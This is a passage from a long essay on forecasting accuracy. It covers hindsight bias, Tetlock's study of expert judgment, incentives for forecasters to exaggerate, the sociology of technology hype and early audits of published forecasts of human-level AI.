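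Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people start from their present view, in which the outcome seems natural, and adjust back toward what they knew earlier, but not far enough. Learning an outcome can be a good reason to change one's mind about how likely it was. If someone draws a blue ball from an urn of unknown contents, blue balls are probably more common than one had reason to think, but the draw does not change anyone's earlier guess.

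The error also makes it harder to learn. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50% may decide to prepare better for 50% events, and the next 30% event will surprise them just as much. Fischhoff later wrote, in a passage that *Hindsight bias* quotes, that people who underestimate past surprises give their own theories "inordinately weak tests".

The effect was much weaker for events that did not happen. Only 57% of the students tended to remember giving those events lower probabilities than they actually had, which could easily be chance. This limits what hindsight bias can explain about AI, because the best-known wrong forecasts, such as Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion by 1967, were about events that did not happen on time. The bias better explains why people forget having dismissed something that later came true. The students also had no copy of their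 answers, whereas anyone can look up a published forecast, so faulty memory protects a forecaster only if nobody checks.

### Tetlock's study of experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from people who made them for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Cato Unbound, the participants were about 280 anonymous volunteers, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Most had doctorates, and they averaged twelve years of experience. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election.

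Cato Unbound reports about 28,000 predictions, while *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) reports more than 80,000. The figures agree if the larger one counts each of the three probabilities separately. Either way, the average participant answered about a hundred questions, enough to measure calibration.

The experts barely beat a baseline that gave all three outcomes an equal chance, which Tetlock compared to the guesses of a chimpanzee. Collins's detailed review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, includes results that popular accounts tend to leave out. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. A simple rule that the recent past would continue did better than the experts, and more elaborate statistical models did much better still. Experts with more years in the field were no more accurate, and experts were at most slightly more accurate within their own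 specialty.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the questions were hard and came with only three answers, all sensible, so random guessing did better than it would in real life. The choices excluded absurd forecasts, such as an economy growing by a million percent. His objection is a good reason not to say that experts know nothing, but it doesn't explain why they lost to the trend rule, which was applied to the same questions and options.

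Good forecasters differed from bad ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes" combine many smaller ones and doubt grand theories. Foxes were more accurate and changed their minds more after a surprise, though still too little. Tetlock calculated how much each expert should have revised their probabilities under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Foxes made about 59% of that revision and hedgehogs 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs revised in the wrong direction.

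According to Keohane's summary of the finding, the experts in most demand made bolder predictions and were wrong more often. This correlation could have more than one explanation. Journalists tend to seek out decisive hedgehogs over foxes who hedge, according to a chapter summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm. Success may also make people overconfident, so that they grow bolder after becoming famous.

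Tetlock thought prominent experts had good reason to avoid being scored. In a passage quoted in *Book review expert political judgment* (2019), he wrote that someone who lives comfortably with "close-to-zero accountability" would have to be "exceptionally honest or masochistic" to give it up. This is plausible, but it's Tetlock's judgment of public life, and the study didn't measure it. The participants were anonymous, so a wrong forecast could not lose them an audience, and their results don't show how much one harms a named pundit.

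### Excuses and when they are fair

The participants had no public audience to appease, but they still made excuses for their wrong forecasts. Many also claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, as the Israeli students did. Accounts of the book describe four excuses that are also familiar from AI forecasting.

"Only the timing was off" is a fair defense if the forecast was mainly about direction, or if the event came soon after the stated date and the forecaster had given a wide range. It is a poor defense of a timeline forecast, because the date is most of what the forecaster claimed to know. A computer did beat the world chess champion, but thirty years after Simon's deadline, and anyone who had planned around his ten-year forecast would have been badly served. If the event still hasn't happened, the defense amounts to a new forecast and should come with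 a new date. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, have both used versions of this defense.

A forecaster who says a prediction almost came true needs evidence that does not depend on the theory behind the prediction. One of Tetlock's questions was whether Quebec would leave Canada. The separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point, though a win would only have begun the process of leaving. A forecaster who had given secession a 50% chance could fairly cite that margin, but one who had called it certain could not, because a result that close shows that certainty was a mistake.

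Some experts said that an outside shock had spoiled the conditions for their forecast, according to SoBrief's summary of *Expert Political Judgment*. This defense is strongest when the forecaster stated the conditions in advance, for example "if funding continues". Otherwise the stated probability should already have allowed for wars, recessions and cancelled budgets. It also matters whether the shock came from outside the field. A British AI researcher in the late 1970s could have blamed slow progress on the cuts that followed the Lighthill report, but the field's earlier disappointments were part of the case for those cuts.

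Forecasters who say "It was the right mistake to make" are arguing that the opposite error would have done more harm. A government may be right to evacuate a town for a hurricane that has a 20% chance of striking, even if the storm turns away. But the forecaster should still say 20%. Inflating the probability to get people's attention gives them bad information, even when the precautions are sensible. Drew McDermott separated the warning from the probability in 1984, when he warned of an AI winter while calling it unlikely.

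Tetlock tested such excuses by adjusting the scores to allow for near misses and for mistakes on the safe side. None of the adjustments closed the gap between the hedgehogs and the foxes. Some hedgehogs argued instead that the questions covered too short a period and that long-run trends would prove them right. Collins points out that the hedgehogs' political views differed so much that only a few of them could be right about the long run.

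Experts also used the excuses selectively. They asked for leniency when their own predictions nearly came true, but almost none extended it to others. They blamed bad luck for failures far more often than they credited good luck for successes. By the end, participants who had started out confident sounded like radical sceptics about whether anyone could forecast politics. A fair test of an excuse, then, is whether the forecaster would accept it from a rival, or would have mentioned it after a narrow success. Tetlock later turned to tournaments, which *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) presents as a way to make such debates more transparent.

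### When it pays to exaggerate

So far the forecasters have at least said what they believed. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, ask when it would pay them not to. In their model everyone shares some public information, and each forecaster also has a private clue, which may be wrong. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two:

honest forecast = (ν × public expectation + τ × private clue) / (ν + τ)

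Here ν is the precision, or reliability, of the public information, and τ is the precision of the clue. If the public expects the economy to grow by 2%, one forecaster's clue points to 6%, and both are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 4%.

In a contest that rewards only the closest forecast and splits the prize among ties, the forecaster has a reason to publish a number above 4%. A forecast of 4% is most likely to be right, but moving a little higher hardly lowers that chance, because the probability curve is flat at its peak. Most rivals are closer to 2%, so a winner further from 2% shares the prize with fewer people. Every forecaster has the same incentive, and Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, derive how far they will move when there are very many of them and only the contest matters. In this example, their formula raises the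 weight on the private clue from 0.5 to about 0.62, and the forecaster publishes about 4.5%.

A forecaster who cares about looking well informed is tempted in the other direction. If readers take forecasts at face value, they can work out the private clue from the published number and later compare it with what happened. The forecaster expects growth of 4%, so he wants readers to believe that his clue was 4%, and he can give that impression by publishing 3%, halfway between 2% and 4%. But sensible readers will see through this, and in the model they can trust only the rough direction of the forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention a report in *The Economist* that a sample of London garbagemen had been surprisingly good at forecasting the economy, and the later paper suggests that the garbagemen had no reputation to worry about.

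Economic theory therefore predicts that forecasters exaggerate only when they gain more from being the one person who was right than from never looking foolish. The evidence on financial analysts is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues cite two studies in which analysts put too much weight on their private information, and a study of stock recommendations that is consistent with following the crowd. Less experienced analysts seem to stay closer to the crowd, perhaps because they still have a reputation to earn.

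Competition for headlines looks more like the contest, since a newspaper has little reason to interview another forecaster who predicts moderate growth when many already have. In principle, readers who understood the contest could correct for the exaggeration and recover the honest forecast. But they would need to know how strong the incentives were, and newspaper readers rarely do.

### What one spectacular hit is worth

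Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct extreme forecast can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. Many of the correct extreme forecasts therefore come from people who overreact to hunches and make such forecasts often.

They tested this on a *Wall Street Journal* survey in which roughly 50 economists forecast interest rates, inflation and other figures every six months. They used the surveys from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists with better records on extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, was the least accurate overall, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to Denrell (2013), in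 *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, ranked first in the survey after correctly predicting high inflation when most others expected it to be low. He had visited a California company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and concluded that people must have money to spend. In the two previous rankings he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

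The reason these economists made extreme forecasts is less clear. Denrell says his study used the survey because its participants, unlike people on television, had no incentive to be bold. But Ottaviani and Sørensen cite the same newspaper's survey as an example of a contest, because it ranks forecasters against each other. Some of the extreme forecasts may have come from poor judgment and others from a gamble on coming first, but readers have reason to discount both kinds.

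Chance alone can give some forecasters a reputation for foresight. Suppose 200 people each make a different long-shot prediction, and each prediction has a 5% chance of coming true. On average, ten will be right. These ten become known as people who saw it coming, and the other 190 are forgotten. If the ten then each make another prediction with the same 5% chance, the expected number of correct predictions is 0.5, and there is a 60% chance that all ten will be wrong.

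The Brier score shows the problem only if somebody scores all 200. If everyone had claimed to be 90% sure, the ten winners would each score an almost perfect 0.01, but the average for all 200 would be 0.77, about three times as bad as always saying 50%. Gardner, in *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, makes the same point about an octopus that picked winners at the soccer World Cup without a miss. The chance of guessing eight coin flips in a row correctly is one in 256, and millions of people were making predictions.

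Denrell goes further and says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. That depends on how common real skill is. Suppose that two of the 200 people can pick long shots that come true half the time. After two rounds, we should expect about 0.5 skilled people and 0.5 lucky ones to have two hits, so a double winner is as likely to be skilled as lucky. If ten of the 200 had that skill, about 84% of double winners would be skilled. Denrell is therefore right only where such people are very rare. They may well be that rare among interest-rate forecasters, but this has to be shown separately for other subjects.

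### How far this applies to AI

In the *Wall Street Journal* data, the forecasts closest to the conventional view were the most accurate, and Marinovic and colleagues assume that public expectations usually point in the right direction. But most forecasts of AI capabilities that came due in 2025 and 2026 predicted slower progress than occurred. If the typical forecast is too low year after year, people who predict faster progress will have good records for some time, and some of them will deserve those records. So Denrell and Fang's result is a reason to check the other forecasts of anyone who expected faster progress than their colleagues, rather than to dismiss everyone who did.

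Ottaviani and Sørensen also assume that forecasters cannot affect the outcome and do not care what investors do with the forecast. Neither assumption holds for much of AI. Newell spent decades trying to develop the computer models of the mind that he and Simon had predicted, and the head of an AI company may need investors to believe a predicted date before the company can afford to try to meet it. Such forecasters have a motive for optimism that neither version of the model includes.

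People who forecast human-level AI also get less feedback than Tetlock's experts or the economists. Tetlock's experts answered about a hundred questions each, and the economists learned within months how accurate their forecasts were. Someone who forecasts human-level AI may publish two or three dates in a career, all decades away. This leaves far more room for the timing excuse, and too few results to tell skill from luck.

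### Credit for odd forecasts that came true

The economist Nouriel Roubini is a counterexample to the opposite complaint, that people who predict something strange are mocked and get little credit when it happens. In 2006 he told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States faced a housing bust and a severe recession. One economist who was there later said that Roubini had sounded "like a madman" in 2006 and was "a prophet" when he returned in 2007.

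If anything, Roubini received too much credit. Heads of state asked him for advice, and Keohane lists several of his later forecasts that failed. Roubini predicted that oil would stay under $40 a barrel throughout 2009, but it ended the year at almost $80. He also predicted that the S&P 500 stock index would fall below 600 that year, but it closed above 1,115.

However, Roubini is well known because people did give him credit, so his case cannot show what usually happens. Hindsight bias gives the complaint some support. If readers come to feel that they expected an event all along, the person who predicted it will seem to have said something obvious. In other experiments, Fischhoff found that people who knew an outcome also overestimated what others could have foreseen without that knowledge. But none of this measures how much credit successful forecasters get. To test the complaint directly,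 researchers would have to record many odd-sounding forecasts in advance and then track the reputations of everyone who made them.

At least one case in AI partly fits this pattern. According to Muehlhauser, AI researchers gave little serious attention to Hubert Dreyfus's largely sound criticism of 1960s methods, though his mistaken claims about digital computers justified giving him less than full credit.

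People do remember some failed forecasts. Denrell gives the example of those who thought Elvis Presley and the Beatles were unlikely to succeed. That was probably a sensible forecast given what they knew, since most new acts fail, but others dug up their remarks afterwards because the outcome was so spectacular. The most overlooked forecasters may be the economists near the middle of the *Wall Street Journal* survey, who were more accurate than those who made bold forecasts.

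## Why audiences take up new technology forecasts after earlier ones fail

Journalists, investors and government funders usually have to respond to a technology forecast years before anyone can check it. Sociologists study these early responses in a field called the sociology of expectations. They ask who puts in money because of a forecast, who changes plans, and who gains if others believe it.

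### How a forecast attracts money and allies

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. The usual example is Moore's law. In the 1960s the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that microchips would keep getting more complex at a steady exponential rate. Chipmakers across the industry believed him and came to use his forecast as a schedule. They kept paying for research into smaller components, which made the prediction come true.

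Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, warn against overstating how far belief in a prediction helps it come true. If belief were enough, any prediction would come true once enough trusted people repeated it. Many people believed Herbert Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion, but it came true thirty years late.

A forecast can win support whether or not it is accurate. Pollock and Williams quote Frank Geels and Wim Smit, who think early promises are high because innovators need to attract sponsors and get onto political agendas, not because forecasters are ignorant. Companies also announce future products to make customers hesitate before buying from a competitor. Governments respond to rivals' promises too, as Britain did when it restored AI funding after Japan announced the Fifth Generation project.

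Funders can back a forecast without thinking it likely. An investor who thinks a project has a one-in-ten chance of returning thirty times the money expects to triple it on average. Such an investor may back many failures in a row without being fooled, so investment in a new forecast is weak evidence that people have forgotten the old ones.

Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) write in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* that hype fosters "a kind of historical amnesia" because it is about the new and rarely the past. Yet they also argue, in a passage that Pollock and Williams discuss, that failed promises damage credibility because others can hold the people who made them to account. The two effects cannot both be strong in the same audience at the same time. Pollock and Williams suggest that which is stronger depends on the promise, since it is hard to hold anyone to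 account for a distant prediction full of technical uncertainties.

### Pig organs, then stem cells

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, followed the promise of xenotransplantation, the use of animal tissue and organs in human patients, from excitement to disappointment. They interviewed researchers, surgeons, officials and patients' representatives. Their account describes the field as of about 2003.

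Transplanting animal tissue into people had failed earlier, and the idea was almost completely discredited until new methods of gene transfer revived it around 1990. Researchers hoped to give pig organs some of the genetic markers of the human immune system so that patients' bodies would accept them. One leading British company expected to be running clinical trials in 1996. A researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if everyone would automatically get a pig heart at fifty.

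A large drug company then invested, and the same researcher thought the market for drugs that suppress the immune system was one reason. Kidney patients' associations pushed hard for progress. The regulators' committee included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone expected transplants of whole organs rather than grafts of cells into the brain.

Most people in the field had thought the main obstacle was hyperacute rejection, the immune system's immediate attack on a foreign organ. They had expected pig organs to behave much like human ones once that was solved. But they ran into further immune barriers and worried that animal diseases might pass to patients. Many researchers left, and the patients' associations stopped campaigning.

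People then placed their hopes in stem cells. The chair of a kidney patients' organization said patients believed that stem cells had overtaken animal organs. A kidney surgeon admitted not foreseeing that xenotransplantation would be "a long haul", but expected stem cells to "move quite quickly". The surgeon thought that putting a pig kidney into a person went against basic biology, and saw no reason to expect such severe obstacles with human cells. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute, which had set off much of the interest in cloning, expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls", because scientists who need money are under pressure to exaggerate. Even this sceptic thought xenotransplantation might return in a "phase two" with new people and better technology, which would make the failure of the 1990s the first phase.

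The surgeon had lived through the failure and described it in detail, so forgetting cannot explain the surgeon's optimism. The surgeon and the Roslin researcher disagreed about why pig organs failed. If the cause was biological, the failure is little evidence about stem cells, but if pig organs fell short because fundraising had inflated expectations, stem cells should fall short too.

Brown and Michael explain the disagreement partly by distance from the research. They draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that people who produce technical knowledge are often less sure of it than people who only use it. The Roslin researcher saw the uncertainties in new biotechnology firsthand, while patients and surgeons mostly heard the promises. The explanation is plausible but rests on a few interviews, and the surgeon had done immunological research and was hardly an outsider. The interviewers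 also invited people to compare the old hopes with the new ones, and people often misremember what they used to expect.

Brown and Michael also point out that a company's founders gain as soon as its share price rises, while investors, patients and public agencies are harmed if the technology disappoints years later. By then the founders may have moved on to another promising field. Brown and Michael give no figures for how often this happens, but it would explain why a disappointment does little to discourage people from making new promises.

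Joly and Le Renard (2021) note in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* that a technological promise may take decades to fulfill. Its backers have to create strong expectations to win support, but the work generally takes longer than expected, so disappointment can set in even when the technology will eventually succeed.

### Firms that sell forecasts

Gartner, an American firm founded in 1979, is the largest company in the business of judging promises about information technology. It sells research to companies and public bodies choosing what to buy. Its "hype cycle" chart shows excitement about a technology rising, collapsing and then partly recovering. Anyone who accepts the chart can treat a failed promise as a normal stage on the way to success.

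The sociologist Arie Rip, quoted by Pollock and Williams, called the hype cycle a "folk theory", meaning that its influence comes from wide acceptance, not systematic research. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and concluded that their hype patterns "vary a lot". Hydrogen energy has been through several rounds of hype since the early 20th century, according to *Reinventing technological expectations and the building of the hydrogen energy business*. A slump in enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence that a recovery will follow.

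Pollock and Williams observed Gartner's analysts and clients over several years. In one case, an English council wanted software for managing its dealings with residents and favored a little-known supplier. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the company and advised against it. The supplier replied that its product did not fit Gartner's categories. Another analyst then met the company, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into Gartner's unfamiliarity with it, but the council soon dropped the supplier anyway. Gartner's opinion influenced the council even though no one had checked how often such opinions had been right.

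Gartner defends some of its judgments carefully. Its "Magic Quadrant" ranks suppliers by how complete their vision is and how well they can carry it out. Suppliers who rank badly complain, sometimes going through the report sentence by sentence. One analyst said a published report took 42 days to get through internal review, and that up to 17 people might comment on a controversial one.

Long-range predictions got much gentler treatment. At an annual conference on technology in higher education, a Gartner analyst told more than 200 people that several of them had asked to revisit his old forecasts. In 1996, he had predicted that distance learning would be "a mainstream activity" on 80% of campuses by 2001. He asked who thought this had happened, and very few people raised their hands. When he asked who had courses taught partly online, a few more did, and he said that part of the forecast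 was coming true.

The analyst had also forecast that Western Governors University, a new online institution, would have a dramatic impact on higher education. The audience laughed at the name. He said that the university had not done much teaching but had made other universities think about technology, and that he had said at the time it would succeed even if it never offered a course. If he did say that, his defense is better than most, but it also makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong.

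Pollock and Williams suggest that such inaccurate predictions do not seem to damage Gartner's reputation, but they call this speculation. They did not measure whether clients check past accuracy or whether a bad record loses Gartner business. People who had given up on Gartner were also unlikely to be in the audience. These clients had asked to hear the old predictions, so they had not forgotten them. Perhaps they were paying for advice on suppliers and treated the long-range predictions as entertainment.

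### WIRED and the Long Boom

Journalists often have few past forecasts to check. Luu, a software engineer who has graded futurists' predictions, notes that only a tiny fraction of people who forecast 10 to 50 years ahead have a track record. The technology magazine WIRED is a useful test case because its archive goes back far enough to compare its forecasts with what happened, and some of its forecasters are still working.

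In 1997 WIRED published "The Long Boom", a cover story by the futurists Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden that predicted 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world. The article predicted that Russia would have the basis of a solid economy by about 2005 and that people would reach Mars by 2020. A sidebar listed ten things that could prevent this future, including an uncontrollable plague and Russia's decline into a kleptocracy.

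Karpf's *The Curse of the Long Boom* describes an essay from before the 2022 US elections in which Leyden wrote that the forecast's "broad-stroke through lines" had "pretty much played out". He conceded that the forecast had been wrong about Mars and too hopeful about the climate, and that all ten spoilers had appeared in some form, but he thought they had not stopped the larger story. He then forecast an even greater boom for 2025 to 2050, with ten new spoilers, and later started a project on the positive possibilities of generative AI.

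Leyden has a case on some points. The number of internet users grew from about 25 million to 4 billion, and China became far richer. But the 1997 article also predicted that everyone would benefit and that governments would welcome immigrants, and a summary that counts only technology and growth leaves out these failed predictions. Karpf objects that people who rework their predictions to show they were right "will never learn a single damn thing".

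Karpf's essay also offers some evidence that audiences remember failed forecasts. The list of spoilers resurfaces on social media every year or so, and readers laugh at how many came true. The new forecast "didn't make nearly the splash" of the first, possibly because readers remembered the earlier miss, or because WIRED had put the first on its cover when the internet was new to most people.

WIRED also devoted its January issues in 1999 and 2000 to predictions by experts and celebrities. According to a summary of Karpf's reading in (Roughly) Daily's *Follow the money*, some contributors were serious, others joked, and some proved prescient. Since WIRED's editors printed jokes alongside serious forecasts, they probably weren't choosing contributors for their accuracy.

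Karpf's essay is a close reading of one unusually optimistic magazine whose politics he criticizes. It does not measure how often reporters mention a forecaster's earlier misses. To measure this for AI, researchers would need to sample articles that report a forecast, record who is quoted and what that person stands to gain, and count how many articles include the results of the person's previous forecasts.

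### The flood that did not come

Many discussions of failed forecasts cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study of a group that was waiting for flying saucers. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that aliens would rescue the believers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretenses. They reported that the believers avoided publicity before the date and eagerly sought converts after it passed without a flood. They attributed this change to what became known as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts. They argued that people who had given up a great deal for the prophecy eased the discomfort by winning others over to it.

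Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' recently unsealed notes and with UFO magazines of the time. The group had been recruiting for months before the date of the predicted flood. The book says that apparently none of the fifty or more editors who received an announcement in August published it, but Kelly found it in a September magazine. Three days before the flood date, Riecken's notes described "a great deal of proselytizing".

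The researchers had also influenced the believers. Martin's group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, and he played along. When no saucer came, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Martin wrote the message that the group's goodness had cancelled the flood only after he came back and declared that his doubts were gone. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the psychologists and their paid observers made up about a third of the membership.

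Kelly found that the group soon broke up. Martin went on teaching for decades, but she never defends the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her writings that followers later compiled. Other researchers who studied failed apocalyptic predictions among Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses generally did not find the burst of recruiting that Festinger's theory predicted. Kelly adds that religious groups that survive a failed prophecy are easier to find and study than groups that collapse, so reviews of known cases make survival look more common than it is.

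Kelly has strong evidence about the recruiting and the researchers' conduct, but weaker evidence that Martin "recanted". Martin told a magazine editor that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and her follower Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted. These statements sound more like reinterpretations than admissions of error. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs after the failure, and that the study's flaws undermine the concept of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly seems to think. Either way, the concept has to rest on evidence other than this study.

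A reply on the forum LessWrong, in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, jokes that by Kelly's account the psychologists behaved much as they said the believers had, because their prediction failed and they still campaigned successfully for the theory. The comparison is fair, but if the psychologists knowingly misreported the results, as Kelly argues, their case is more about dishonesty than self-deception.

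The study therefore cannot support the popular claim that people believe a forecast more strongly after it fails. The original book does say that the Laugheads were waiting for another saucer in May 1955. Kelly notes that this date came from a rival psychic, so it does not show that they still believed Martin's prophecy. It suggests that the failure had discredited Martin and her date, but not the wider belief that aliens were coming. This evidence concerns one family and comes from a book of doubtful reliability, but an investor does something similar, perhaps with much better reasons, when they lose faith in one company's timetable and back another company in the same field.

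### When an old miss is weak evidence

Giving a new forecast a hearing after an old one fails can be good reasoning. Suppose an editor thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be careful, with 60% of forecasts coming true, or a promoter, with 20%. The next forecast then has a 40% chance. If it fails, the chance that the forecaster is careful drops from one half to one third:

P(careful, given a miss) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3

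The next forecast still has a 33% chance of being right, so the editor has little reason to stop listening. After five misses in a row, the chance is about 21%, almost the promoter's rate, and the editor should have noticed the misses by then.

An old miss is even weaker evidence against a new forecast when the new one comes from someone else and concerns a different technology. Simon's chess deadline was about hand-written rules running on the small computers of the 1950s, so its failure is little reason to doubt forecasts about neural networks trained on modern hardware. Anyone who dismissed recent AI forecasts because those of the 1960s had failed would have done badly, since most forecasts of AI capabilities that came due in 2025 and 2026 were too slow.

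The argument that the technology has changed since the last failed forecast is weak because people can nearly always make it. Supporters of xenotransplantation could say this in 1990, and they were right: gene transfer was new, and it did help with the obstacle that worried them most. The forecast of trials in 1996 still proved too optimistic because there were other obstacles. A real advance is a good reason to reconsider an old promise, but the new date is reliable only if the forecaster also has some reason to think that no other obstacles of the same size remain.

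Audiences who dismiss a failed forecast because the technology has since changed should behave differently from audiences who have forgotten it. They should know about the forecast and be able to explain why it failed and what has changed. They should lose trust in someone who keeps making the same forecast by the same method. They should also disregard a forecaster's old successes along with the old failures, since the change in technology would make both irrelevant.

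An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would show some readers a new forecast alone and others the same forecast with a reminder of an earlier miss, and vary whether the technology had changed in between. If readers had simply forgotten the miss, the reminder should lower their trust whether or not the technology had changed. If they had already taken the miss into account, the reminder should make little difference in either case. If they had forgotten it but reason well once reminded, the reminder should lower their trust mainly when the technology had not changed. In Brown and Michael's interviews, people gave thoughtful reasons for treating stem cells differently from pig organs, but the interviewers had prompted the comparison, so the interviews do not show how many people would have thought of the earlier failure on their own.

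## The first audits of published AI forecasts, 2012 to 2020

Complaints about failed AI forecasts usually rest on a few quotations from people such as Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tried to assess the published record as a whole. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that paid for the data when it was called the Singularity Institute. They found that experts' dates for human-level AI varied widely, and that the pattern of dates looked much the same for experts, for amateurs and for forecasts that had already failed. Other researchers later re-examined the data and found problems with parts of this result.

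### From 257 statements to 95 dates

For the institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, the earliest from 1950. These included plans such as building an AI from a scanned human brain, warnings about mass unemployment, and philosophers' arguments that AI is impossible. Only 95 of the 257 gave a date for human-level AI.

Restricting the analysis to those 95 left out some of the most sceptical people, because those who argued that no machine would ever think gave no date.

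The 95 forecasts came in many formats, and Armstrong converted each of them to a single year.

| What the source gave | Year recorded |
|---|---|
| A range of years | The midpoint, rounded down |
| A year with a 50% chance | That year |
| A survey of several experts | The median expert's year |
| Only a date for partial AI, or for AI far beyond human level | That date, unchanged |

Dating some forecasts took guesswork. "Within thirty years" could be a range, which would put the date 15 years ahead, or a deadline, which would put it 30 years ahead. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong released one copy of the data with the estimated dates and one without, and asked readers to use the second to make their own estimates. One of the forecasts is Armstrong's own, a 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he classed as non-expert and said he no longer stood by.

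### What the dates looked like

Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the forecasts as expert because their forecasters worked in AI or a related field. The other 33 came from journalists, writers and other amateurs.

The experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. This disagreement is the paper's best evidence of poor accuracy because it does not depend on when AI arrives. If one expert says 2030 and another says 2080, at least one of them will be wrong by 25 years or more.

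Forecasters most often chose a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. The pattern gives some support to the old joke that AI is always 20 years away, but nearly two thirds of the forecasts fell outside the range.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that expertise added nothing, since the forecasts of experts and non-experts looked almost identical on a graph. That is harder to accept, because with groups this small, chance could easily hide a real difference of 15 percentage points. They concede that two groups can also have the same spread of dates and differ in accuracy. Only 15 of the 95 forecasts had failed by 2012 and nearly all the rest were still open, so the data could show whether forecasters agreed, but mostly not whether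 they were right. The median date was 2030, which may yet prove about right, though many readers in 2012 took it as a sign of the usual optimism.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly of WIRED proposed in 2007. Under this law, people predict that a technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of these (22%) placed AI within five years of the expected death, before or after. If dates were spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after, about 18% would fall in that window by chance, so the law has hardly any support.

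### Why experts might do badly at this

Psychological research on which kinds of task experts do well had led Armstrong and Sotala to expect poor AI forecasts. Experts tend to be good at tasks that they repeat often, can break into parts and can learn from quickly. Forecasters of human-level AI get little such practice, and they are predicting a machine that has never existed. Of ten conditions that favor good judgment, AI forecasting clearly met only one, which was that people expect some errors.

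They also argue that if people with the same training and experience reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions cannot have come from the training and experience. This goes a little too far, because one expert may have used the same experience better than another, but an outsider usually cannot tell which one did.

They also distinguish "grind", meaning hard work and money, from "insight", meaning new ideas. People can estimate grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but rarely absurdly late. Insight is much harder to predict. The paper's example is the Riemann hypothesis, where mathematicians wisely didn't try to predict the date of a solution.

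Many AI forecasters estimated the computing power of the human brain, worked out when computers would match it, and gave that year for human-level AI. This calculation makes sense only if the remaining work requires effort but no new insights. Armstrong and Sotala criticized forecasters for often failing to argue for that assumption, but still preferred explicit models to expert intuition, because simple formulas often outperform the experts who designed them. Readers can also see what a model assumes.

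### A second look at the same data

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, published a reanalysis called *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The group removed duplicates, statements that weren't about general AI, surveys (which the original data had treated as single forecasts), and repeat forecasts that the same person had made less than ten years apart. It also added some forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed. The number of forecasts fell from 95 to 65, but the median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030.

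The data needed cleaning. For example, the original list counted the 63 respondents to the 1972 survey of computer scientists as one forecast, and Grace noticed that the same survey seemed to be listed again under other researchers' names.

A less obvious problem arises when people answer a question about a fixed date. In a case that AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes, somebody had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The original data recorded the "within 70 years" answers as forecasts of 70 years and ignored the rest, so the date came from the question and not from the people who answered it. Similarly, the data included Ray Kurzweil's side of a bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but not Mitchell Kapor's side, that no computer would. (To pass the test, a machine has to be taken for a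 person in conversation.)

AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single date with two: the earliest year in which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, and the latest year in which it implied the opposite. The medians were 2037 and 2033, respectively. Under Armstrong's rules, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be dated 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. The new rules also produce an odd result, turning "AI will obviously exist before the year 3000" into a forecast for 3000.

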